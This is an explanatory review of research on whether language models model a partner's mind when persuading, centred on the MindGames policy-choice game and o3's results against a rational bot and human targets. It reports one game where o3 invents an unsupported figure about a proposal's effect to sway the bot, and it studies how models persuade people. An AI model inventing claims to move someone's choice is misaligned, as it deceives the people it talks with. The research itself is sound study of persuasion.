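# Measuring whether language models track and steer a conversation partner's changing beliefs

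## What it means to track and steer someone's beliefs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe by talking with them, but it is less clear how they do it. A model may work out what the other person believes and wants and choose its words to fit, or it may use arguments that work on most people. Researchers have built tests to distinguish between these two possibilities. In each test, one party, the persuader, tries to change the belief or choice of another, the target, over a conversation of several turns.

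Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, give the example of talking someone into a vegan diet. Suppose Ana wants Ben to go vegan. She could start with the climate, but she doesn't know whether he cares about it, so she asks what has kept him from trying the diet. Ben replies that he feels bad about the animals, but he gets home at seven and thinks vegan cooking takes all evening. Ana tells him about a lentil curry that takes twenty minutes. Ben accepts this but asks whether he would get enough protein. Ana then stops talking about cooking time and tells him how much protein lentils contain.

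Ana tracks Ben's beliefs by keeping a correct, up-to-date account of them. He first believes that the cooking is slow, then that it isn't, then that protein is a problem. She steers his beliefs by choosing each remark for the change she expects it to make in them. Someone at the next table could track Ben's beliefs without steering them. Ana could also track well and steer badly, if she noted Ben's worry about time and then recited emissions figures. Testers have the most trouble with the case where Ana asks nothing and recites every fact she knows about vegan food, including the lentil curry, because Ben might end up just as convinced.

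A formula makes the difference more exact. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* models a speaker who wants a listener to believe in some state of affairs *w\**, which may or may not be the true one. The persuasive value of an utterance *u* is

U(*u*) = ln P(*w\** | *u*),

where P is the probability that the listener would give to *w\** after hearing *u*. The model adds this to the value of informing the listener truthfully, with a weight β on the persuasive part, so that a speaker with β = 0 only informs. Steering means choosing *u* to make U large. Tracking means having the right P for this listener and revising it after every turn. A speaker with the wrong P can still steer, but towards the wrong remark. Nor does steering require a false statement: as *Controlling the message* points out, politicians describe the uncontroversial parts of their proposals and leave out the rest.

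### The false-belief task and its shortcut

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. The term goes back to a 1978 paper in which Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Critics soon pointed out that an individual can predict what another will do without having it (Bloom and German, 2000). If there is chocolate in the basket and B is looking for food, A can expect B to go to the basket because A knows the chocolate is there, without reasoning about B's mental states.

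Researchers are therefore interested in false beliefs, where what someone thinks and what is true point to different actions. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Children who take account of Sally's belief will say the basket, while those who go by where the marble really is will say the box. Children of three and under reliably fail. The standard view is that children master the task at around four and that this marks the arrival of a full theory of mind. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) set out to test this view in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*

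But a child can also answer "the basket" by using a rule about where people look. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of Harold, who saw a Lebanese food truck in the north lot this morning. The truck has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north for lunch by inferring what he believes from what he saw, then inferring his plan from that belief and his appetite. Or she may just have noticed that Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck. Both methods give the right answer, but the second doesn't require reasoning about his beliefs. "People look where they last saw it" is a shallow heuristic, a rule that often works without any model of the particular person.

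The rule fails if a colleague phones Harold to say that the truck has moved, because he will then go south, where he has never seen it. Ho and colleagues add that Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty lot, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla or his grandmother there.

Developmental psychologists still disagree about whether young children pass by using a rule of roughly this kind. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes one candidate, called perceptual access reasoning. A child using it assumes that a character who saw the object move knows where it is and will search correctly, while a character who was out of the room doesn't know and will search in the wrong place. The child can do this without attributing a belief to anyone. The rule would explain why children who have just learned to pass false-belief tasks begin to fail easy control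 tasks about characters whose beliefs are true. If the character left the room at some point, a child using the rule expects a mistake even though the character's belief is correct. The rival explanation is that the control question is so trivial that it confuses children.

Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, defend the rival explanation with a story about two characters, one with a true belief and one with a false one. A child who goes by reality would get only the true-belief question right, and one who goes by perceptual access would get only the false-belief question right. Children did well on both. Fabricius, who defends the perceptual access account, replied that the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.55, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko answer that this average includes children who had failed a false-belief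 screening test, and that among those who passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. The analysis was exploratory, but it seems a good reply to Fabricius. It doesn't rule out Grace's rule, because a child who expects people to look where they last saw the object would also get both questions right, as long as the character with the true belief had seen it in its final place.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of spectator tests, in which the subject answers questions about characters it never interacts with. First, a subject can pass by associating people with places, without understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Second, the subject only observes, whereas people mostly use theory of mind on someone they are interacting with. Third, the tests require only predictions, but people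 also use theory of mind to decide what to do. Psychologists have addressed some of these problems separately. In "active helping" studies, a child takes part by helping an experimenter get a toy, but Moore and colleagues think such tasks don't test causal understanding. In the "strange stories" task, children explain why a character bluffed or was sarcastic, which requires reasoning about mental causes, but they are again only spectators.

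Researchers have mostly given language models spectator tests too. The usual format, described in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), is a story, a question and a set of options with one correct answer. Models may also have memorised the classic stories and their answers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes are common in training data. Even without memorisation, a model that can predict another agent's mental states may not adapt its behaviour to the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the ability to adapt in this way functional theory of mind.

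### From predicting people to planning around them

Theories help people bring things about as well as predict them. Ho and colleagues give the example of a theory of cooking, which nobody thinks is mainly useful for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. Similarly, Grace might want to help Harold find a food truck rather than predict where he will go for lunch. Moore and colleagues build on this argument and use the term "planning theory of mind" for using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change those states.

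Steering someone requires a causal understanding of their beliefs, while an associative understanding is enough to predict what they will do. Suppose Harold uses the south door of the building only when the truck is in the south lot. Seeing him at that door is then strong evidence that he is heading to the south lot, so P(south lot | south door) is high. Now suppose Harold wrongly believes that the truck is in the north lot, and Grace urges him to leave by the south door. He will step outside and turn north. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(south lot | do(south door)) is low, where "do" marks an event that somebody brought about rather than merely observed. Associative understanding gives only the first probability, and Grace needs the second to choose what to do. She would do better to have Harold look out of the south window, because seeing the truck would change the belief that is sending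 him north.

Ho and colleagues also describe a harder version, in which Grace wants Harold to find the truck but doesn't want their officemate Luke to hear about it. She announces that there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Both men now believe this, but only Harold wants a t-shirt. Grace would hardly have learned to use t-shirts to get someone to a food truck by observing lunches, however many she saw. She finds the plan by combining what she knows each man wants with a belief that she can give to both.

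People can also influence each other without planning. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may come to use it more without thinking about why it works. Ho and colleagues call this habit and identify it with model-free reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out which actions tend to be rewarded without learning what effects they have. They think habits plausibly underlie a large share of everyday influence, and that planning matters most when the goal or the constraints are new. A language model trained on enormous amounts of human conversation could have many good habits. Ho and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell whether a person's successful intervention came from theory of mind or from habit, and the question is no easier to answer about models.

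Studies of children's persuasion come closest to an answer. In a 2000 study by Bartsch and London, summarised in *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022), children aged 4 to 12 had to pick the best argument for persuading a character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. The best argument depended on the mother, and children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks chose better. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Peterson and colleagues tested theory of mind in 167 children aged 3 to 12, some of them deaf or autistic, and had them take part in unscripted persuasive conversations. Richer, more informative arguments became more common with age in every group. In *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument*, a study of 253 children aged 4 to 8, understanding false beliefs predicted whether a child would refer to the parent's point of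 view.

The link between theory of mind and persuasion is not straightforward. Barajas and colleagues asked 143 children to persuade a friend's mother to give them the last slice of cake. Only the children's understanding of emotions, not their understanding of beliefs, predicted their persuasion scores. Those scores were also partly a measure of theory of mind, because an argument earned more points if it concerned the listener and if it appealed to a mental state. The study did not test whether the arguments would persuade a real listener. Moore and colleagues object that many of the child studies offer a forced choice between a few options and are too simple to show differences among adults.

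### The parts of a multi-turn test

Testing an adult or a language model therefore requires a longer conversation and a target whose mind the tester knows something about. The target can be a scripted program, a second language model playing a person (a simulated target), a participant acting out assigned values, or a participant with their own values. In MindGames, a game about choosing between policy proposals, Moore and colleagues used all of these except the simulated target. Each step away from the scripted program made the test more realistic but gave them less control.

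The tester also needs a hidden state, which is something about the target that the persuader can't see and that determines which words will work, such as what the target already knows or how much it values each outcome. The tester can write down this ground truth for a scripted target, but has to estimate a person's own values, for instance from a survey, and a mistake in the survey can then look like a mistake by the persuader. It helps to run the same task in two versions. In the hidden condition the persuader has to discover the target's knowledge and values, and in the revealed condition the tester tells the persuader what they are. The tester can then count appeals, which are questions to the target about what it knows or values, and disclosures, which are statements that give the target a relevant piece of information. Ana's opening question to Ben was an appeal, and the mention of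 the twenty-minute curry was a disclosure.

The belief readout is how the tester finds out what the target believes, through a survey, a choice or a rating. A single choice at the end shows whether the persuader won, but not when the target's view moved or which remark moved it. A readout after every turn would show that, though repeatedly asking people what they think may itself affect what they think. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) defines a turn-by-turn task in which the persuader infers the target's intention, desire and belief from the conversation so far, then picks a strategy. The turn counts as a success if the target's desire then shifts towards the goal, so a persuader could succeed while being quite wrong about the target's beliefs. To measure tracking, the tester also has to check the persuader's account of the target against the hidden state.

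A success rate means little without a comparison, such as human persuaders playing the same game or a persuader that discloses facts at random. Random disclosure is a weak baseline, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that beating it does not rule out simple heuristics. A persuader built to follow such a heuristic would be a more demanding comparison.

Most research on persuasion by language models uses a simpler design, which measures people's beliefs before and after they talk to a model. Moore and colleagues cite studies that found effects on policy views and belief in conspiracy theories, among other things. With a suitable control group, a change in belief is good evidence that the model influenced people, but it doesn't show how. The model may have relied on memorised arguments, rhetorical technique, or facts that happened to be new to the person. A failure to persuade doesn't show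 how well the model understood the person either, since it could understand them perfectly and still have nothing to say that would change their mind. To find out how the persuader works, a tester has to change the hidden state, keep the rest of the task the same, and see whether the persuader's choices change too. If Ben instead has free evenings and no interest in animals, an Ana who asks questions will make a different case, while an Ana who recites everything will make the same one as before.

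Researchers disagree about what such tests have found so far. Moore and colleagues argue that language models persuade people without modelling their minds. Others think language models can model a person's mind, and act on what they find, when the task calls for it. A third view is that current tests cannot distinguish a persuader that models its target's mind from one that relies on good shortcuts. Moore and colleagues concede that their own behavioural results "do not uniquely identify an underlying mechanism".

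## The case that models do not plan around hidden beliefs

The view that models persuade without modelling minds depends on an earlier claim that models don't find out what they need to know about the target. Moore and colleagues made this claim in 2025, suggesting that models do well on spectator tests because of "simpler predictive abilities" and that people are better at counterfactual planning, which means working out what someone would do if they learned a particular fact. Their evidence comes from MindGames, which a persuader can win reliably only by asking the target what it knows and values, then choosing facts to suit the answers. In the experiments that matter most for the claim, the target is a rational bot, a scripted program that changes its choice only when disclosed information makes another option better by its fixed values.

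### The rules of MindGames

The two players discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three attributes, so there are nine facts. In one of the five cover stories, the proposals are AI policies and the attributes are safety, development speed and public trust. The other four concern settlements on the Moon, ocean energy, the education system, and a school that may stop serving meat.

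The game assigns the target a value for each attribute: +1 if it likes the attribute, 0 if it is indifferent and −1 if it dislikes it. The target then scores each proposal as

V(*p*) = Σ *v*(*a*) × *e*(*p*, *a*),

where *v*(*a*) is its value for attribute *a*, *e*(*p*, *a*) is the effect of proposal *p* on that attribute (+1, 0 or −1), and the sum runs over the three attributes. An effect that the target doesn't know about counts as 0. The target chooses the proposal with the highest score.

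The persuader sees all nine facts and has instructions to win the target over to one particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of the facts. Moore and colleagues generated 10,000 games with a constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations meeting a list of conditions, and sampled 100 of them. In each game, the target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal. If it learns all four, it switches to the remaining proposal and the persuader loses. The persuader therefore has to disclose two facts and withhold the other two. The game needs three proposals because with only two, a persuader could win by reciting everything it knew, without asking what the target knew.

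The persuader sends eight messages of up to 300 characters each and may not misreport a proposal's effects. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, only labels the disclosures and appeals in each message. The formula determines the bot's choice, and a script supplies its replies. The bot repeats back what the persuader discloses, answers questions truthfully, and responds to anything else by saying that it is a perfectly rational agent. It never volunteers information, and enthusiasm or urgency has no effect on it. The labels are fairly reliable. In 74 messages from this and later experiments, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a human rater agreed 89% of the time on disclosures and 95% on appeals. In every disagreement about a disclosure, GPT-4o had missed one that the rater saw.

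In the revealed condition, a panel on the persuader's screen lists the target's values and the facts it already has, so the persuader can win with one message containing the right two facts. The hidden condition has no such panel, and Moore and colleagues treat a better-than-chance score there as the sign of planning theory of mind.

### A worked game

This invented game is close to one that Moore and colleagues use as an illustration. Proposal A only raises speed, by 1. B raises speed and trust by 1 each, and C lowers safety by 1 and raises trust by 1. The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, but it doesn't know about A's effect on speed, either of B's effects, or C's effect on safety.

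| What the target has learned so far | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | +1 | C |
| A raises speed | +1 | 0 | +1 | C |
| A raises speed, C lowers safety | +1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | +1 | +2 | 0 | B |

The target first chooses C because the only benefit it has information about is C's effect on trust. If the persuader reveals that A raises speed, A ties with C, but the target keeps its earlier choice when there is a tie. It switches to A once the persuader also reveals that C lowers safety. If the persuader then reveals that B raises both speed and trust, the target switches to B.

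Now suppose the target dislikes speed but is otherwise the same. It still starts with C. The persuader makes the same two disclosures, but this time the news that A raises speed lowers A to −1, making the persuader's own proposal the worst of the three. The news about safety lowers C to 0, level with B, and the target stays with C.

No disclosure would win this version of the game, so the solver would have discarded it. But a target that dislikes speed appears in winnable games with other proposals. In the example from Moore and colleagues' 2025 paper, the persuader wins by disclosing that A slows development down and that C speeds it up. In the hidden condition, a persuader who hasn't asked what the target likes can't tell whether "A speeds things up" counts for or against A. The persuader can ask what the target knows and likes in a single message, which leaves seven messages to use the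 answers.

### The chance of winning by luck

A persuader can also win the hidden condition without asking anything, if it happens to disclose the right facts. This happens much less than a third of the time, even though there are three proposals, because the target always starts with a wrong choice and makes a different wrong choice if it hears everything.

Moore and colleagues work out the odds for a persuader who draws *n* of the nine facts at random and may draw the same fact twice. Two facts win the game, two spoil it and five make no difference. Each draw avoids the spoiling facts with probability 7/9, so all *n* draws avoid them with probability (7/9)^*n*. The draws then come from the seven other facts. The probability of never drawing one particular winning fact is (6/7)^*n*, and the probability of drawing neither winning fact is (5/7)^*n*. Subtracting (6/7)^*n* once for each winning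 fact removes the cases where both are missing twice over, so (5/7)^*n* has to go back in. The probability of winning is

P = (7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

This chance is 2.5% with two draws and peaks at about 7.5% (0.221 × 0.340) with six. With twenty draws it is under 1%, because a persuader who discloses that much has almost certainly spoiled the game. When Moore and colleagues tested persuaders against the bot, they set the passing threshold at 10%, so that passing would mean doing better than random disclosure with any number of draws.

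This baseline, which they call generous, is not generous for every game. The formula counts any draw that includes either spoiling fact as a loss. In the worked game, one of those facts alone only brings B level with A, and a target that has already moved to A will stay there. Counting those cases as wins gives a persuader who draws six facts a 12% to 16% chance of winning, depending on how the bot breaks a tie between two proposals it has not chosen before.

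### How people and models scored

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played up to five games and earned a dollar for each win. In total, they played 202 games in the hidden condition and 199 in the revealed condition. People won 29% of the hidden games, well above the baseline, and 22% of the revealed ones. Individual results varied widely, with some people winning every game they played and others winning none.

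The main model in the study was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate reasoning at length before it answers. It won 78% of the revealed games, far more than people did. Its score in the hidden games is less certain because Moore and colleagues report inconsistent figures. They report that people scored 11 points higher, which implies a score of about 18% for o1-preview. Elsewhere they give its usual score as 20%, and the 68-point gain they report for the revealed condition implies 10%. About 18% fits their statistical comparison with people best.

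At 18%, o1-preview clearly did worse than people, but it may still have done better than chance. If the 200 games were independent, its score would be statistically well above the 10% expected by chance. But the difference was not significant (p = 0.133) in an analysis that allowed for differences between the five scenarios. The 10% baseline is also too low for games like the worked example, so some of the apparent margin over chance may not be real.

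DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won around 70% of the revealed games. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which are not reasoning models, won 20% or less. In the hidden condition, all of these models scored about the same as o1-preview. Reasoning ability therefore gave a large advantage only when the models were shown the target's mental state.

OpenAI released a stronger reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, and Moore and colleagues tested it on the same games. They had predicted that it would beat the baseline in the hidden condition. It won 6% of the hidden games and 65% of the revealed ones. The 6% is below every estimate of what luck would achieve, so the doubts about o1-preview's score don't apply to it. The comparison with people reuses the 2025 human data, so it is not a second, independent measurement of how well people do. The conditions were also not quite equal, because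 people could learn from one game to the next, and some began winning after their first, while the models started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

Models have improved a lot since o3, so these scores can't show how a current model would do. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) describe MindGames as the closest earlier work to their own paper, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They found that GPT-5 beat human participants at giving characters specified beliefs by moving people and objects around, though that task has no hidden beliefs to ask about. In a separate interactive test, *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, models still lag behind humans on key measures.

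### Asking and telling

The transcripts suggest why the models lost. Moore and colleagues counted how often a persuader asked about all of the target's relevant knowledge and values. People did so in about 40% of games. No model did so in more than 23%, and the lowest figure was zero. These counts include broad questions such as "What is your top choice?", which touch on both knowledge and values. Excluding those questions lowers the figures for both people and models, but people still ask far more than models.

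In the hidden condition, o1-preview already disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. The model chose those facts before learning anything about the target. On average, people asked about 1.7 items of the target's knowledge and one of its values in their first message, while o1-preview asked about 0.6 of each.

Disclosing too much can also lose the game for good. Once the target knows enough to see which proposal is best for it, nothing the persuader adds will change its choice. Moore and colleagues call this a sink state. o1-preview reached one about an eighth of the time in the hidden condition and almost never in the revealed condition, so it could hold facts back when it was shown the target's values. People did so at similar rates in both conditions. Sink states account for only a small share of o1-preview's losses, though. In most of the games it lost,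 it could still have won but didn't find the right facts to disclose.

The models also gained little from the extra messages, doing about as well with one as with eight. None of the people had won a hidden game after their first message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. This difference is what one would expect if people used their early messages to collect information and the models used theirs to repeat the case for the proposal.

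A win doesn't show that a model worked out what its target values. In one of its wins, o1-preview was arguing for proposal A in the AI policy story and praised A for speeding up development. Several messages later, it said it understood that public trust was important to the bot. By the bot's next reply, A had become its first choice. Only in the seventh message did o1-preview ask which attributes mattered to the bot, and the bot answered that it disliked all three, including speed and trust. The model had won with an argument suited to a target with the opposite values. Moore and colleagues think o1-preview's hidden wins came mainly from happening to disclose the right facts in this way.

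By contrast, a person who won a game in the education story first asked the bot which proposal it was choosing, then what it liked and disliked. The bot replied that it disliked all three attributes. After one failed attempt, the player pointed out that C would increase economic competitiveness and A would decrease it, and the bot moved from C to A. Harm to the economy would be a strange reason to give most people for supporting a policy, and the player could use it only because the bot had stated its values.

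The counts for o3 show a similar contrast with people, although o3 did ask questions. Moore and colleagues give these averages per game:

| Persuader | Appeals, hidden | Disclosures, hidden | Appeals, revealed | Disclosures, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The game requires two disclosures, and people made only slightly more than that. In the hidden condition, o3 made more than twice as many. Moore and colleagues describe its disclosures as scattershot and people's as surgical. By their formula, someone who drew five or six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time, close to o3's win rate.

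o3 made 4.7 appeals per game, so a failure to ask doesn't fully explain its losses. In one published game that it lost, it seems to have asked too late and then made poor use of the answers. It opened by praising A for raising speed and trust. Only in its fourth message did it ask whether the bot counted both as good things, and the bot answered that it disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner. Later, after learning that the bot also disliked safety, it claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects. The game specifies only whether each effect is an increase or a decrease, so o3 had made this figure up. The claim had no influence on the bot, which went back to repeating that it was perfectly rational. This one game may not be typical, but a persuader trying to find out what would move the bot had no reason to keep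 making arguments that the bot's rules ignore.

Moore and colleagues raised o1-preview's hidden score considerably by changing the prompt or the game's format, so the model's failure to ask is not a fixed limit on its ability. Their claim is about what models do when given the same instructions as people. Those instructions do warn that the other player may not know everything about the proposals and may have any set of preferences.

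### The inference to an associative style

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and models have different styles of theory of mind, in that people can reason causally about the target's mind while o3 relies on associations. They think o3 is like the Grace who predicts where Harold will go for lunch from the rule that he goes where he last saw the truck.

They argue that in the revealed condition, the persuader can match the target's likes and dislikes to a list of effects, since both are on the screen, and rely on the rule that people choose whatever best fits their preferences. In the hidden condition, it first has to notice that it doesn't know what the target wants, then think of questions to find out, judge when it has heard enough, and imagine how the target would respond to each possible disclosure. An associative style of reasoning would be enough for the matching but would fail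 at the rest. o3's scores fit this account, with a gap of 59 points between the conditions.

They also argue that asking good questions is itself a sign of a causal model. A persuader has a reason to ask what the target likes only if it already understands that the target's likes and information together determine the target's choice.

In 2025, Moore and colleagues wrote that planning theory of mind appears "cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". They were more careful in their 2026 paper, reporting no evidence of the ability in o3 and acknowledging that limited working memory or trouble with multi-step planning could produce the same scores.

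The weakest part of the argument is its description of the revealed condition as a matching task. To win the worked game, a persuader has to find effects that the target likes, but it also has to recognise that B's benefits are attractive and leave them out for that reason, and that praising A isn't enough while C is level with it. These are judgements about how a disclosure would affect the target's choice, and associations alone don't provide them. A persuader could still win through what Ho and colleagues call habit if the situation were familiar enough, but the solver generated these games from thousands of combinations, and o3 won 65% of them.

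Moore and colleagues partly grant this. They write that the revealed condition requires a basic level of planned intervention, and that an agent that does well only in that condition has a limited capacity for planning theory of mind. In discussing their later experiments, in which o3 did much better against people than against the bot, they divide the task into eliciting information about the target and computing which disclosures will change its choice. They attribute o3's failure to the eliciting. This seems to describe the results better than "associative" does, because o3 could usually find a plan that would work on a target when it was given the target's beliefs and values, but seldom learned them in time when it wasn't.

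Moore and colleagues also say that o3's behaviour changed less between the conditions than people's did, as if it were not very sensitive to what it knew about the target. Its appeals did change less, falling by 1.4 per game in the revealed condition while people's fell by 2.7. But its disclosures changed more, falling by 1.3 while people's hardly changed. Since o3 disclosed fewer facts and won ten times as often when it could see the target's values, what it knew about the target made a large difference to what it said.

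### Why people gained nothing from being told

The human results are difficult to fit into this account. People won 29% of the games in which they had to discover the target's knowledge and values, and 22% of the games in which this information was on the screen. The difference was not significant, but people who win by modeling the target's mind should do better when they are given the information.

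Moore and colleagues also expected people to do better in the revealed condition. They registered that prediction in 2025, and the results didn't support it. In their 2026 paper, they list the lack of a gain among the signs of planning theory of mind, because an agent that relies on it should do well in the hidden condition and benefit little from the revealed one. They then count the scores from the same 124 people as evidence for the causal interpretation. A result that contradicted the theory's first prediction shouldn't count as support for a revised version of the theory. New human data could support it, but the comparison with o3 includes none.

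Moore and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result, including that people may have used the same strategy in both conditions out of habit. When broad questions are included, people asked about everything relevant in a similar share of games whether or not the answers were in front of them. Asking has no obvious benefit in the revealed condition, though they point out that it could be a sensible habit with real people. It still complicates the causal interpretation, because some of the asking didn't come from people noticing a gap in what they knew. o3's human rivals did adjust somewhat, making an average of 3.4 appeals when the panel was there, compared with 6.1 when it wasn't.

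People may also have found the game too hard to benefit from the panel. A persuader may have to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions. This would fit Ho and colleagues' view that planning is demanding even with a good causal model, because it requires holding several candidate plans in mind and comparing them. A participant could understand how beliefs and desires lead to choices and still lose track of which fact would determine the choice between A and C. Another possible cause is a difference between the two sets of participants. Moore and colleagues first ran the two conditions together, but an error forced them to run the revealed condition again later.

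If difficulty is the explanation, the human score in the hidden condition would understate how well people model minds, because it also depends on memory and arithmetic. The 23-point lead over o3 would then understate the difference in how well people and o3 find things out. If habit is the explanation, the lead may partly reflect a rule such as "ask before you make your case", which a person can follow without modelling anyone. The participants' individual games could help separate these explanations. If participants who asked about everything before disclosing anything won most of their hidden games, and chose different facts for targets with different values, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal model than the average score is.

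## The case that models persuade people without modelling them

o3 won only 6% of its games against the rational bot when it had to discover the bot's knowledge and values for itself. Moore and colleagues then gave it the same task with people as targets. It won about half of those games when it knew nothing about the target at the start, and it asked them almost nothing. They conclude that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind, because people respond to many things that the bot ignores.

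### Replacing the bot with people

The bot is useful because a persuader can hardly win except by disclosing the right facts. Real listeners can be persuaded in other ways, so a persuader that fails with the bot might still do well with people. Moore and colleagues made the target more realistic in two steps.

Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people for what they call role-play persuasion, some as persuaders and some as targets. Each target took over the bot's role, with the same partial list of facts and a set of assigned values, such as liking safety, disliking development speed and not caring about public trust. Targets earned a dollar each time they made the optimal choice by those values. The researchers still knew what each target was supposed to know and want, but they no longer controlled what targets said, how targets chose between equally good proposals, or whether targets stayed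 in role.

In real persuasion, which involved 79 people, targets used their own values. Before playing, they rated on a five-point scale whether they would prefer each attribute to increase or decrease. Moore and colleagues reduced the answers to like, indifferent and dislike, then looked for a game that fitted them. The target's values were therefore an estimate. For example, someone who wanted slightly more ocean energy and much healthier seas got a +1 for both. The target's values could also change during the conversation, so a persuader could win by convincing someone to care less about an attribute. The proposals were still invented, so a win didn't mean that someone had given up an opinion they held before the study.

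### How often people and o3 succeeded

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | People | 34% (44 games) | 35% (62 games) |
| Role-play | o3 | 51% (43 games) | 66% (35 games) |
| Real values | People | 37% (57 games) | 54% (48 games) |
| Real values | o3 | 43% (23 games) | 94% (18 games) |

Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that language models outperformed human persuaders in all conditions. The percentages support this, but o3's lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition, both in role-play (p = 0.005) and with real values (p = 0.013). In the hidden condition, the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58), though o3 clearly no longer did much worse than people, as it had against the bot.

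Seeing the target's knowledge and values made a significant difference in only one case, raising o3 from 43% to 94% with real values (p = 0.005). People's rise from 37% to 54% was not quite significant (p = 0.077), and neither o3 nor people gained significantly in role-play.

o3 was also the only model in these experiments, and models can differ a lot on related tasks. Of the six that Slater and colleagues tested on inducing beliefs through actions, only GPT-5 beat people.

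### What the bot would have chosen

To find out how the persuaders won, Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each conversation. They applied the bot's formula, with the target's values, to the facts the persuader had disclosed and noted which proposal ranked highest. If o3 had won by disclosing the two right facts and withholding the two wrong ones, the same conversation would also have persuaded the bot.

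The same disclosures would almost never have persuaded the bot. In the hidden condition of role-play, o3 persuaded 51% of its targets, but its disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games (one of 43). People persuaded 34% of their targets, and their disclosures would also have persuaded the bot in 2% of games. In the revealed condition, the bot would have switched in 17% of o3's games and none of the people's. With real values, across both conditions, o3 won 66% of its games and would have won 12% against the bot, while people won 45% and would have won 4%.

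Nearly all of the wins, for both the human persuaders and o3, therefore came about in ways that the original game was designed to exclude. People had won 29% of their hidden games against the bot, so at least some of them could choose disclosures well, but they seem to have mostly stopped doing so when the target was a person.

The 17% for o3 is also puzzling, because o3 won 65% of its revealed games against the real bot with the same kind of information on the screen. One possible reason is that the bot reports which proposal it prefers, so a persuader can see that an argument has failed and try another fact. A person who says "sounds good" gives the persuader no reason to look for a better argument.

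The analysis depends on GPT-4o detecting every disclosure. Moore and colleagues compared its labels with a human rater's and found that it had missed 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. A bot working from an incomplete list would switch less often, so the 2% may be too low. But the error is probably not large enough to explain the result. If GPT-4o misses about a quarter of disclosures at random, it would detect both winning facts about 58% of the time. If all of o3's wins had come through the right two facts, its 51% would have appeared as about 30%.

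### Why people were easier to persuade

One explanation is that people volunteer what the bot reveals only when asked. Appeals fell steeply once the targets were people, as these averages for the hidden condition show:

| Target | People's appeals | People's disclosures | o3's appeals | o3's disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Role-play | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
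| Real values | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

The targets still revealed about as much as the bot had, and o3's targets revealed more. In one role-play game about school lunches, o3 opened by arguing for proposal B. The target replied that they would go with A and explained that A was good for animal welfare and kept student choice high. o3 learned the target's current choice and two of the reasons for it without asking a question.

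Moore and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in conversation cooperate by offering relevant information. A language model trained mostly on cooperative conversation may be good at using what people offer but struggle when a partner offers nothing. A talkative target also makes the hidden condition more like the revealed one, where o3 had done well even against the bot.

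But cooperation can't be the whole explanation, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. If o3 had used what people volunteered to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too.

People also treat ties differently from the bot. In a tie, the bot keeps its earlier choice, which always hurts the persuader. Moore and colleagues gave human targets no such rule. In role-play, people chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61% of games. In another 20%, they chose a different proposal that was just as good for them, given what they had learned. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's, judged by all the facts, and they virtually never did worse.

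Persuaders won about 45% of all the role-play games, and the bot would have given them about 4%. That gap of roughly 40 points is almost the same as the 39% of games in which people and the bot chose differently, so nearly every disagreement must have gone the persuader's way. About half of the disagreements were ties, in which the target may have gone along with the persuader simply because they had nothing to lose. A persuader can benefit from that without modelling the target or using clever rhetoric.

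People can do better than a perfectly rational bot because the bot considers only the facts it has. In the game worked through earlier, a bot that hears only that A raises speed stays with C, although all the facts together favour A over C. A person who trusts the persuader and switches to A ends up better off.

The comparison with the bot also shows that the human persuaders' role-play targets were not choosing at random at the end, even though people persuaded only 34% and 35% of them, close to the one third expected by chance. Random choices would often have been worse than the bot's, but the targets' choices were not often worse.

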